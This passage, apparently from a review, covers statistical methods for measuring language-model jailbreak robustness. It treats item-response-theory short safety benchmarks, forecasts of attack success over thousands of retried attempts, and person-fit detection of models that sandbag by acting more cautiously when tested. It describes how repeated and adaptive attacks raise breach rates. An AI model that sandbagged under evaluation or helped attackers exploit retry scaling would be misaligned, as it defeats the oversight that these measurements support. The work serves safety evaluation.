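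Jailbreaks may be harder to predict than ordinary questions, because a small change in wording can turn a refusal into a breach while hardly changing the embedding. The formula also has no term for the part of the difficulty that the text does not explain. Suppose the formula predicts θ − b = 3 for some model, which gives a breach probability of 4.7%, and the errors in predicted difficulty have a standard deviation of 1. The 95% interval for the breach probability then runs from 0.7% to 26%. The prediction would work better as the centre of a prior that is updated with a few attempts on the new prompt.

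## What have psychometric studies of language model benchmarks found?

In most psychometric studies of language models, researchers have tried to shorten benchmarks rather than estimate a probability for each prompt. Running thousands of questions on every new model is expensive, and researchers can use IRT to choose which questions to keep. They did this first with capability tests, such as exams in mathematics or general knowledge. Large studies of safety benchmarks followed in 2026.

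### Short versions of capability tests

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, estimated a model's score on a whole benchmark from 100 questions. They fitted a multidimensional IRT model to existing results, grouped questions with similar parameters and kept one question from each group. They also used IRT to fill in the answers to questions that the model never received:

estimated score = (sum of scores on questions asked + sum of predicted probabilities for the rest) / number of questions

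On MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, Maia Polo and colleagues' best method estimated recent models' full scores with an average error of 1.9 percentage points. With 100 questions, over 99% of the terms in the formula are predicted probabilities. The total can be accurate even if the probabilities for individual questions are wrong, because the errors may cancel out. They warn that the estimate will get worse if a badly specified IRT model makes the probabilities inaccurate.

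A similar project, metabench, followed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that metabench and tinyBenchmarks both reduce leaderboards to 1–3% of their questions.

These short tests give every model the same questions. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) instead chose questions to suit each model. They estimated question parameters from 102 models and then tested six others at many points during training. On MMLU, their method used one-fiftieth as many questions as random selection, yet it predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark better and its scores fluctuated less between training checkpoints. The IRT scoring mainly improved the predictions, and the adaptive choice of questions mainly reduced the fluctuations. Fitting a separate one-dimensional model to each of the six benchmarks worked better than fitting a multidimensional model or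 a single ability for all six.

### How an adaptive test works

An adaptive test sends the model the remaining prompt with the most Fisher information, a² · P(safe) · (1 − P(safe)), at the current estimate of θ. The first estimate is usually the average θ of the models used to estimate the prompts' parameters, and the test ends when its prompt budget runs out.

A prompt's information is highest when θ equals its difficulty b, where it reaches a²/4. The information from different prompts adds up, and with a standard normal prior the standard error of θ is approximately

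SE = 1 / √(1 + total information)

Suppose a model has θ = 0. A prompt with a = 2 and b = 0 provides information of 1, so ten such prompts reduce the standard error to 0.30. A prompt with a = 2 and b = −3 provides only 0.01, because the model almost certainly refuses it. Even 100 of these easy prompts would leave the standard error at 0.71.

### Fewer prompts for safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied these methods to eight benchmarks with 5,255 items and up to 192 models. They collected one response per model and item at temperature 0. Five of the benchmarks contain harmful requests. The other three are OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that look harmful), TruthfulQA (tests for common falsehoods), and Health-ORSC (a health benchmark).

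For each of 20 random splits, they estimated the item parameters from three quarters of the models and tested the short versions on the rest. About ten adaptively chosen items predicted the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. The rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.92 to 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings. The advantage shrank quickly with more items, and with 50, random selection was at least as accurate on five of the eight benchmarks.

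Spagliardi and colleagues studied six benchmarks with 29 to 82 models each. They measured how well a short test reproduced the full-benchmark ranking of ten models held out from parameter estimation. The table gives the number of adaptively selected items needed for a rank correlation of 0.90, and compares adaptive and random selection at that test length.

| Benchmark | Total items | Adaptive items needed | Adaptive | Random |
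|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | not reached by 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Adaptive testing cut the number of items needed by at least 80% on five benchmarks, though random selection did just as well on HarmBench. On SafetyBench, random selection needed only about 556 items to reach 0.90. One likely reason is that only 19 models remained for estimating the parameters of more than 11,000 questions. With so few models, some questions will seem highly discriminating by chance, and an adaptive test will tend to select those.

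On AIR-Bench, random selection matched adaptive selection at around 50 items. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that this happened because the benchmark has few highly discriminating prompts. An adaptive test soon runs out of them, while a larger random sample is likely to include some.

A fixed short test is simpler to use because every model gets the same prompts. One version adds whichever prompt most reduces the total standard error across the models already tested. It used 80% to 92% fewer prompts on most benchmarks where it reached the target, and 99.8% fewer on AIR-Bench.

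The benchmarks behind these savings measure different things. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and Spagliardi and colleagues count a correct answer as unsafe. A model that knows little biology therefore gets a high θ even if it would never refuse a request. Only the benchmarks with free-text responses to harmful requests measure something close to robustness against breaches.

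### Do prompts need different discriminations?

Both studies used the 2PL rather than the Rasch model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked this choice with a likelihood-ratio test, which measures whether the extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would. The test rejected the Rasch model's assumption of equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks. AIC, a measure of fit with a penalty of 2 points per parameter, also favored the 2PL. BIC, whose penalty is about 5 points per parameter with 170 models, favored the Rasch model on seven benchmarks.

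All three criteria evaluate a model on the data used to fit it. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) instead tests predictions on held-out responses from 81 language models to 398 HarmBench prompts. With one trait, the 2PL model did much worse than the Rasch model, with a log score of 0.470 compared with 0.330 (lower is better).

The 2PL fit probably failed, so this result is not strong evidence against the model. The 2PL becomes a Rasch model when all prompts have the same discrimination, so a good 2PL fit should match the training data at least about as closely as the Rasch model does. However, the published AIC values imply a training log score of about 0.47 for the 2PL and 0.31 for the Rasch model, where lower is better. When Stewart and colleagues used three traits, the problem disappeared and the 2PL scored slightly better than the Rasch model, 0.258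 to 0.263. Discriminations do seem to vary, but estimating them improved the predictions very little.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tried adding a floor to the probability of a safe verdict. This improved AIC only on HarmBench, perhaps because the judge sometimes labels harmful responses safe, which would give even the least robust model some safe verdicts.

### Are models near the ceiling really different?

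Spagliardi and colleagues found that rankings by θ and by the raw safety score had a correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. This is unsurprising, because the two rankings would be identical under the Rasch model, and the 2PL makes them differ only by weighting the prompts differently.

Zhang and colleagues found a lower correlation of 0.81 in their multilingual data, where 43% of model configurations moved by ten or more places. Much of the difference is probably because θ in their model measures robustness in English, while the raw rate averages over ten languages. Within each language, the correlation was above 0.90.

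It is unclear whether IRT is more useful when nearly all models score close to 100%. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 0.95, but their θ values ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that IRT can distinguish models that look equally safe on the raw score. Stewart and colleagues excluded the same benchmark from their analysis because almost every model passed almost every item.

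The scores at the two ends of this group were 0.957 and 0.999. On 1,000 prompts, that is 43 breaches against one, a difference too large to be chance and already clear from the raw counts. The range of θ is wide partly because the log-odds scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. If all 1,000 prompts were identical, with a = 1 and b = 0, the best-fitting values of θ would be 3.1 and 6.9, even though θ would then add no information beyond the raw score.

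The stretching also magnifies small errors. A second breach would lower the safer model's θ from 6.9 to 6.2, and a single mistake by the judge could have the same effect. The standard normal prior that Spagliardi and colleagues used also lowers the estimate for one breach, from 6.9 to 5.1. At θ = 5.1, the predicted number of breaches is about six, but the model had only one, so an evaluator who used this θ to predict breach probabilities would overestimate them about sixfold.

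Differences in θ near the ceiling can therefore be real, but their size depends heavily on the assumed curve and prior. The adaptive-testing results cannot show that θ ranks these models better than the raw score, because the raw score is their standard of correctness. A better test would estimate θ and the raw breach rate from half the prompts and compare how well each predicts these 67 models' breaches on the other half.

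### One robustness or several?

Predicting breach probabilities from a single θ assumes that models differ along one dimension. The main studies disagree about this.

Zhang and colleagues found one dominant trait behind results on MultiJail, a multilingual benchmark. They used factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying traits that could explain the correlations in the results. Each trait has an eigenvalue, which measures how much variation it accounts for. The largest eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second largest, well above their threshold of 3 for using a single trait. On XSafety, another multilingual benchmark, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

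They cite research suggesting that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls refusal. This gives limited support because, even if every model had one such mechanism, developers could train it to respond to different requests in different models, which would then differ along several dimensions.

The choice of models may also make a single dimension fit the data better. Eight of the 61 configurations were non-reasoning versions of Grok, with an average θ of −0.36, compared with 0.92 for all configurations. A large gap between one group of related models and the rest can produce a strong first factor even if the remaining models differ in more complicated ways.

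Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate θ for each of their eight benchmarks and then ran a factor analysis on those values for 134 models. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They chose three:

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | Language models |
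| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text similarity; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

OR-Bench-Hard runs in the opposite direction because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Its scores therefore correlated negatively with scores on the harmful-request benchmarks, at between −0.67 and −0.77, and averaging them together partly cancels out what the benchmarks measure. Reversing the sign of the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging raised the rank correlation between 25 random items and the full suite from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger improvement than any item-selection method achieved.

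Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they cannot clearly decide between two and three factors, though one standard criterion favoured two. The third factor may partly reflect the scoring method, because it connects the only two benchmarks scored by string matching. As the comparisons of judges showed, string matching can give very different results from a model judge.

The two studies disagree partly because one used a single set of harmful prompts, while the other combined benchmarks for clearly different things, including truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and robustness to harmful requests. This does not explain all of the disagreement, because HarmBench, Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench all contain harmful requests but belong to three different factors.

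Stewart and colleagues found several dimensions within HarmBench alone. They gave each language model separate traits for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. On held-out responses, this reduced the log score from 0.322 for the best one-trait model to 0.258, which means the typical probability assigned to the actual verdict rose from about 72% to 77%. The copyright trait was the most distinct, correlating at 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two, probably because reproducing a text depends on whether the language model memorised it. Without the copyright prompts, two traits still predicted slightly better than one, with log scores of 0.278 and 0.293 respectively.

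This may explain why adaptive testing helped on HarmBench in one study but not the other. Spagliardi and colleagues used all 400 prompts, including the 100 about copyright. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a version with 296 prompts, which apparently left out the copyright section. A test that selects prompts by a single θ should work better on the smaller, more uniform version.

A single θ can also make prompts look unfair to one developer's models. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models of similar overall robustness, and found 13 HarmBench prompts on which the two groups differed by more than chance would explain. When they matched models separately on each type of request, only one such prompt remained. They caution that matching this way may have hidden real differences between the developers.

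The correlation between traits can substantially change a predicted breach probability. Suppose a language model has θ = 2 on direct requests, and a prompt has a = 2 and b = 0. A one-trait model would predict a breach probability of 1.8%. If the prompt is actually about copyright, and robustness on copyright has a correlation of 0.45 with robustness to direct requests, the language model's expected θ on copyright is only 0.9. The breach probability at that θ is 14%, and the 95% range for θ gives probabilities from 0.5% to 84%. For a prompt with a longer context, where the correlation is 0.785, the breach probability at the expected θ is 4%, with a range of 0.4% to 33%.

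One θ is therefore a reasonable starting point for a set of similar requests scored by the same judge. For a mixed benchmark, the analyst should give each type of request its own θ and let the traits be correlated. Responses to direct requests then help to estimate robustness to other types, but only to the extent that the traits are correlated. Harmless requests should have their own trait, because a model's willingness to answer them is not robustness.

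### From scores to single prompts

Fonseca Rivera et al. and Spagliardi et al. show that short tests can recover language models' scores and rankings. This is only weak evidence that a fitted model estimates each prompt's breach probability accurately, because errors on individual prompts can cancel out in the average. If a fitted model predicts 10% for two prompts whose true probabilities are 0% and 20%, its prediction for the average score is exactly right, even though each individual prediction is off by 10 percentage points.

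Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted IRT models to all eight benchmarks together and predicted the responses of language models left out of the fit. The log score per response (lower is better) was about 0.416 with one trait, 0.384 with three and 0.380 with four. But neither they nor Stewart and colleagues compared IRT with each prompt's plain average over other models, and that kind of average was a strong baseline in the multilingual study.

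One application does use the probabilities of individual prompts. A *person-fit* statistic measures how unlikely a model's pattern of responses is, given its estimated θ. Failing easy prompts while passing difficult ones, for example, is an unlikely pattern. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this statistic to look for *sandbagging*, in which a model behaves differently because it is being tested. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible, either on all HarmBench prompts, only in their weakest harm category, or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

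At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of normal models, the statistic detected at least 80% of the runs with selective caution but only 35% of the runs with caution on every prompt, because a uniformly cautious model looks much like a more robust one. In the uniformly cautious runs, the instruction raised θ by a median of 1.69, which cuts the odds of a breach by a factor of about five for a prompt with a = 1. If a model behaves this way without being told to, its estimated breach probabilities will be lower than those in ordinary use, however well the IRT model fits.

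Detecting an unusual pattern over 200 prompts does not require an accurate probability for any one of them. Models with the same θ can receive different verdicts on many items. A 40-item test could not distinguish the two models in 41 of 8,911 pairs on any of the eight benchmarks, yet the models in such a pair received different verdicts on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total.

The 2PL can fit these disagreements by giving the items intermediate probabilities, such as 0.3. But when each model answers each item only once at temperature 0, such a value mostly describes the share of similar models that fail. An evaluator therefore needs repeated responses from a particular model to estimate its p.

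## Can a fitted distribution predict the risk from repeated attempts?

An attacker with a script can send the same harmful request thousands of times, while an evaluator can rarely make more than about a hundred attempts per prompt. Counts from 100 attempts are consistent with a range of values for ASR@1000, so a single forecast requires assuming a shape for the population distribution, usually a beta distribution. Beta forecasts have been fairly accurate for ten times as many attempts as the evaluator made, but forecasts for even more attempts depend on prompts whose breach probabilities are too small to measure.

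### Why the safest prompts matter most

The probability that a prompt with breach probability p has no breach in N attempts is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. For N = 1,000, this is practically zero if p = 0.1, 37% if p = 0.001 and 99% if p = 0.00001. ASR@1000 is therefore roughly the share of prompts with p above 1/1,000. Raising a prompt's p from 0.05 to 0.5 increases its contribution to ASR@1 tenfold but has practically no effect on ASR@1000.

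For a single prompt, the chance of no breach falls exponentially, because each attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. But in published jailbreak data, the average of this chance over prompts often falls much more slowly, following a *power law* in which every tenfold increase in N multiplies this average by the same factor. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed both patterns in data on 159 HarmBench prompts, with target models from the Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini families, and in mathematics problems.

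The two patterns are compatible if enough prompts have a tiny p. Suppose half the prompts have p = 0.1, a quarter have p = 0.01, an eighth have p = 0.001, and so on. The share of prompts without a breach is then 65% after 10 attempts, 33% after 100 and 16% after 1,000. It halves with each tenfold increase in N, although the share within each group falls exponentially. Once nearly all the prompts in one group have been breached, most new breaches come from the next group.

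Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. If the density of p near zero behaves like C · p^(b − 1), averaging e^(−pN) over that density gives

1 − ASR@N ≈ ∫ C · p^(b − 1) · e^(−pN) dp = C · Γ(b) · N^(−b)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The last step substitutes u = pN, which moves all the dependence on N outside the integral. Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so ASR@N can follow a power law only if the density of p near zero does too.

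Llama 3 8B doesn't fit this pattern, as its ASR@N rose faster than any power law allows. Random variations had breached all 159 prompts within the budget, so there was no group of very safe prompts to slow the rise in the average. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers aim for a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to striking regularities. If so, a new benchmark could easily behave differently.

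### The beta forecast

Feng and colleagues turned this argument into a forecasting method called SABER (Scaling-Aware Best-of-N Estimation of Risk). The first step is the beta-binomial fit, which estimates α and β from n attempts per prompt. Averaging (1 − p)^N over a beta distribution only adds N to the exponent of 1 − p, so the result is a ratio of beta functions:

1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

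For large N, the second ratio of gamma functions approaches N^(−α), which gives the power law

1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the constant in front is 1.69, and the unbreached share is 27% after 100 attempts, 11% after 1,000 and 4% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in N multiplies the unbreached share by 10^(−0.4), or 0.40. With α = 0.15 the factor would be 0.71, so a smaller α means the attack success rate climbs more slowly. This follows from Feng and colleagues' own formula, although they at one point describe a small α as a sign of rapidly growing risk.

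Their preferred version replaces the constant with a measurement. The evaluator already knows ASR@n from the n attempts, and dividing the power law at N by the power law at n cancels everything except α:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n / N)^α

If ASR@100 is 80% and α = 0.4, the forecast for ASR@1000 is 1 − 0.20 × (100/1000)^0.4, or about 92%. This *anchored* estimator starts from the observed rate even if the beta distribution fits poorly overall, but the growth beyond n attempts still depends entirely on the fitted α. Feng and colleagues also provide the method as a Python package.

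### A test on 159 prompts

Feng and colleagues tested the forecasts on the same 159 HarmBench prompts and twelve combinations of attack, target and judge that they used to check the beta distribution. One attack randomly alters letters and capitalisation, one uses a trained model to write a suffix for the request, and one uses a reasoning model to rewrite it. The targets were Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. Each prompt received 10,000 attempts per combination. They drew 100 of these at random, used them to forecast ASR@1000, and compared the forecast with the value from all the attempts, repeating the draw five times.

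The average absolute error was 1.66 percentage points. Plugging each prompt's raw rate into 1 − (1 − p)^1000 gave an average error of 12.04 points. These are five of the twelve combinations:

| Attack | Target | Judge | Actual ASR@1000 | Raw rates | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Altered letters | GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
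| Altered letters | GPT-4.1-mini | Model judge | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Rewriting | Llama-3.1-8B | Model judge | 92.7% | 73.3% | 90.6% |
| Suffix | Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The raw-rate method is a weak baseline. A prompt with no breach in 100 attempts has a raw rate of zero, so its predicted chance of a breach is zero for any number of attempts. One breach is enough to raise the rate to 0.01, which puts the predicted chance of a breach within 1,000 attempts over 99.99%. The method's forecast for ASR@1000 is therefore almost exactly the observed ASR@100. Its error of 12 points is the average increase in the success rate between attempt 100 and attempt 1,000, and SABER predicted most of that increase.

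SABER forecast too low a rate in nine of the twelve combinations and too high a rate in two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate, and underestimating is the worse error in a safety forecast. The errors also look larger as a share of the prompts that remain unbreached. In the third row of the table, SABER predicted that 17.5% of prompts would still be unbreached after 1,000 attempts, but the actual figure was 11.4%.

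### Rankings that change with N

The ranking of attacks can change as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with the HarmBench classifier as judge, the suffix attack had a higher ASR@1 than the altered letters, but the altered letters had the higher success rate by N = 15. After 1,000 attempts, the altered letters had breached 93% of prompts and the suffix attack 75%.

The fitted distributions explain the reversal. For the suffix attack, α = 0.16 and β = 0.44, so the mean of p is 27%, but much of the distribution lies very close to zero. For the altered letters, α = 0.37 and β = 2.14. The mean is lower, at 15%, but far fewer prompts have a p very close to zero. If attackers can retry easily, a developer who compared the two attacks at ASR@1 would prepare for the wrong one.

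An evaluator can also turn the formula around and ask how many attempts an attacker needs for a given success rate. For a target of 95%, the anchored version gives

N ≈ n · [(1 − ASR@n) / 0.05]^(1/α)

Feng and colleagues report three such forecasts based on 200 attempts per prompt. They predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These forecasts were good, but all three targets were close to the 200 attempts already made. For more distant targets, the exponent 1/α magnifies small errors. The suffix attack on GPT-4.1-mini had an ASR@100 of about 63%. Under the formula, reaching 95% would take 27 million attempts if α = 0.16, but about 2 million if α = 0.20.

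ASR@N also assumes that all N attempts target the same request. A company may care more about the chance that any of its users obtains a harmful response. If each attempt uses a new request drawn at random, the chance of at least one breach depends only on N and the mean of p, and equals 1 − [β / (α + β)]^N. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, this is 99.99% for N = 100, while ASR@100 for a single request is 74%.

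### Sending more attempts to prompts that rarely breach

Kazdan and colleagues independently arrived at the beta-binomial forecast in October 2025. They wanted to improve on the common practice of plotting measured success rates against N on log-log axes and extending a straight line through the points.

This practice has several statistical faults. Ordinary regression assumes independent points with equal noise, but these points all come from the same counts, and some are much noisier than others. The line can also fit the curve at small N and miss its shape at large N. Suppose the unbreached share is 0.8 · N^(−0.5) + 0.05 · N^(−0.1). The first term dominates for small N and the second for large N. A line through the values at N = 1 and N = 10 predicts an unbreached share of 1.2% at N = 10,000, but the true share is 2.8%. In their tests, the regression sometimes predicted success rates above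 100%.

The earlier distributional method by Schaeffer and colleagues consistently underestimated success rates at large N. It sorts the prompts' raw rates into bins and fits a distribution to the bin counts, which puts too much weight near p = 0. Fitting the beta-binomial model directly to each prompt's success count avoids this problem.

Kazdan and colleagues also changed how the evaluator spends the attempts. In their *dynamic sampling*, the next attempt always goes to the prompt with the fewest breaches so far, and ties go to the prompt with the fewest attempts. A prompt that breaches early then waits until the others catch up, which leaves more attempts for prompts with a small p. For a simpler estimator based on raw rates, they show that the ideal number of attempts on a prompt is proportional to

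√(p · (1 − p)^(2N − 1))

This is largest at p = 1/(2N), so to forecast ASR@1000, an evaluator who knew every p would make the most attempts on prompts with p near 0.0005. The beta-binomial likelihood can handle the unequal numbers of attempts for the same reason it can handle attack programs that stop at the first breach.

Kazdan and colleagues tested the whole procedure on programming, mathematics and jailbreak data with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. Using 10,000 attempts in total, or roughly 50 to 100 per problem, it forecast results for up to 1,000 attempts more accurately than the two older methods. Dynamic sampling's contribution is less clear, because the older methods used the same number of attempts on each problem, and Kazdan and colleagues say the effect is hard to isolate in real data.

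A simulation with 64 problems and only 256 attempts in total separates the effect of the fit from that of the sampling. With the binned method, the typical error in the predicted success rate after 1,000 attempts was about 17 percentage points with equal sampling and 5 points with dynamic sampling. With the beta-binomial fit, it was 0.4 points with equal sampling and 0.2 points with dynamic sampling. Changing the fit reduced the error far more than changing the sampling. However, the simulation favours the beta-binomial fit because the true probabilities came from a uniform distribution, which is a special case of the beta. Dynamic sampling also helps little when most prompts rarely breach, as is usual with a well-defended model, because there are then few prompts whose attempts can be reassigned.

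### Is the tail really a power law?

Two papers from 2026 challenge the power law in different ways. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong attack can replace it with something close to exponential growth. Their theorem depends on the smallest breach probability in the population, p_min. If the share of prompts near this minimum follows a power law with exponent ν, then for large N

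1 − ASR@N ≈ C · (1 − p_min)^N · N^(−ν)

When p_min = 0, the exponential factor equals 1 and the unbreached share follows the power law. When p_min is above zero, the share eventually falls exponentially. With p_min = 0.002, the exponential factor reduces the share to 14% of the power-law value after 1,000 attempts, and to almost nothing after 10,000.

In experiments by Halder and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B followed a power law on plain harmful requests but clearly departed from it when the attack added adversarial text. A stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law even under attack. They conclude that whether a model follows a power law depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

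A judge's false positives could produce the same curve, because they can keep the judged breach probability above zero even on prompts that never breach.

Biroli's explanation is that the exponential phase comes from the limited number of prompts. With 400 prompts, the unbreached share is an average of 400 exponentials. Once N is large enough, nearly all of it comes from the prompt with the smallest p, so the average falls at that prompt's exponential rate. In Biroli's data for Qwen2.5-3B, with Granite Guardian as the judge, the exponential phase began at around 100 attempts. As the explanation predicts, larger random subsets of the prompts stayed on the slower curve for longer. Granite Guardian's false positives on the hardest prompts also contributed to the exponential phase.

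The two explanations make different predictions for larger benchmarks. If an attack raises p above some minimum for every possible prompt, adding prompts will not postpone the exponential phase indefinitely. If the phase comes from the length of the prompt list, it will keep moving to larger N as prompts are added. Biroli tested this only on data from random perturbations, so Halder and colleagues may still be right about stronger attacks.

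### A tail that keeps getting thinner

Biroli also disputes the power law. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of p roughly follows a normal distribution across prompts, so p is approximately log-normal. Very safe prompts therefore become rare faster than under a beta distribution. Under a beta distribution with α = 0.4, the share of prompts below a small threshold falls by 60% each time the threshold falls tenfold. Under the log-normal distribution that Biroli fitted to Qwen2.5-7B with Granite Guardian as judge, about 0.3% of prompts have p below 0.0001 and 0.003% have p below 0.00001, a drop of 99%.

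The exponent of the power law should therefore rise slowly with N instead of staying fixed. For Qwen2.5-7B, with the HarmBench classifier as judge, Biroli measured these exponents:

| Attempts N | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local exponent | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

If the exponent had stayed at 0.24 after N = 100, about 44% of the prompts still unbreached then would have remained unbreached at N = 3,000. The measured exponents imply about 22%. A forecast with a fixed exponent therefore underestimates the later success rate, which might also explain why most of SABER's errors were predictions that were too low.

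Biroli then compared three forecasts, all fitted with at most 100 random variants of each prompt and tested on up to 10,000. The table shows the typical factor by which each one missed the unbreached share, where 1 is perfect:

| Target and judge | Log-normal | Beta | Power-law line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench classifier | 1.04 | 1.55 | 2.62 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, both judges agree | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.72 |
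| Qwen2.5-7B, Granite Guardian | 1.23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench classifier | 1.07 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both judges agree | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The log-normal forecast was the most accurate in every row. It was also more accurate than the beta on prompts left out of the fit. Biroli fitted each distribution to a random half of the prompts and predicted the unbreached share of the other half. With either the HarmBench classifier or the agreement of both judges, the log-normal was off by a factor of 1.05 to 1.16, compared with 1.27 to 1.61 for the beta.

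This is good evidence against a fixed exponent for these two models. It is weaker evidence that risk can be forecast from few responses, because the log-normal fit used 300 responses to each of the 100 variants, or 30,000 per prompt, three times the 10,000 attempts it was forecasting. Most of the data also come from one kind of perturbation, random noise in the model's numerical representation of the prompt, which an outside attacker could not apply. A smaller check with altered characters gave the same general shape but different parameters.

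On 200 HarmBench prompts judged by Granite Guardian, the log-normal forecast again beat the beta: it was off by a factor of 1.3, compared with 1.5 for the beta. With the stricter labels, between 86 and 135 prompts had no breach in 1,950 attempts, and all three methods were accurate to within about 10%. The stricter labels made the comparison uninformative, because so little changed between the fit and the test that almost any distribution would have forecast well.

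### What a tenfold forecast cannot confirm

The same caution applies to SABER. Feng and colleagues took the 100 "observed" attempts and the true ASR@1000 from the same pool of attempts on the same 159 prompts. The test therefore shows the method can predict later attempts on a known list of prompts. When they fitted the distribution to only 80 of the prompts, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.1 points. This suggests the fit carries over to similar prompts from the same benchmark, though not necessarily to other kinds of request.

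A test with N = 1,000 attempts per prompt gives almost no information about prompts with p far below 1/1,000. Suppose 90% of prompts have p above 0.01. ASR@1000 is 90.0% if the other 10% have p = 0 and 90.1% if they have p = 0.00001, a difference no evaluator could detect with 159 prompts. After a million attempts per prompt, the success rate is still 90% in the first case but practically 100% in the second. A beta distribution that predicts ASR@1000 perfectly could therefore be badly wrong about the success rate after a million attempts in either case.

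Distributions with different tails can also give similar forecasts until the number of attempts becomes large. On Qwen2.5-3B, with Granite Guardian as judge, Biroli found the beta and log-normal forecasts equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, three times the number used for fitting. Kazdan and colleagues note that even 10,000 attempts per prompt cannot measure probabilities below about 0.0001, while AI companies need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts. For such forecasts, an evaluator should fit several plausible distributions, including one with a share of prompts at p = 0, and report how much their forecasts differ.

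### When attempts are not independent

All these forecasts assume that p stays fixed from one attempt to the next. Each attempt in the evaluation must therefore randomize everything the attacker would randomize. Suppose that half of all random variants of a prompt have a breach probability of 0.2 and the other half have 0, averaging 0.1. Ten attempts with a fresh variant each time have a 65% chance of at least one breach. Ten responses to a single variant have only a 45% chance, because the attacker may have picked a useless variant. An evaluator who collects many responses to one variant will underestimate the risk from an attacker who keeps changing it.

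Adaptive attackers are a more serious problem. Many attacks use each refusal to improve the next request, so p can rise as the attack proceeds. If p starts at 0.001 and grows by 10% with each attempt, the chance of at least one breach within 50 attempts is 70%, compared with 5% if p stays at 0.001. No distribution fitted to independent attempts can capture this growth, because the data don't include any attacker's response to a refusal. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from their method, and Biroli's model does not cover them either.

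The provider can also respond, for example by suspending an account after a series of suspicious requests, which would make the forecast too high. If the provider does nothing, a correct forecast for independent attempts is a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve, because an attacker who can adapt can also choose to retry. To estimate the risk from adaptive attacks, an evaluator has to run complete attacks, count each one as a single attempt, and repeat them on the same prompts.

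## How many prompts, models and repeated samples are needed?

The answer depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. For a fixed number of responses, the plan that gives the most precise average breach rate gives the least precise estimates for individual prompts.

### One prompt's breach probability

The standard error of a raw breach rate is √(p(1 − p) / n), so halving it takes four times as many attempts. These are 95% Wilson intervals for three observed breach rates:

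| Observed rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24–76% | 40–60% | 47–53% | 49–51% |
| 10% | 1.8–40% | 5.5–17% | 8.3–12% | 9.4–10.6% |
| 1% | – | 0.2–5.4% | 0.5–1.8% | 0.8–1.2% |

In the top row, the interval narrows from 53 percentage points to 19, 6 and 2. The intervals for rare breaches are narrower in percentage points but much wider relative to p. With 100 attempts and one breach, the upper end is about 30 times the lower end.

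The relative error of an estimated breach probability p depends mainly on the number of breaches observed. With k breaches, the standard error is roughly 1/√k of the estimate, so estimating p to within 20% (two standard errors) takes about 100 breaches. That requires about 1,000 attempts if p = 0.1 and 100,000 if p = 0.001.

Many prompts on a well-defended model will have no breaches at all. The upper 95% bound on p is then the value at which n safe responses in a row would have had only a 5% chance:

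(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

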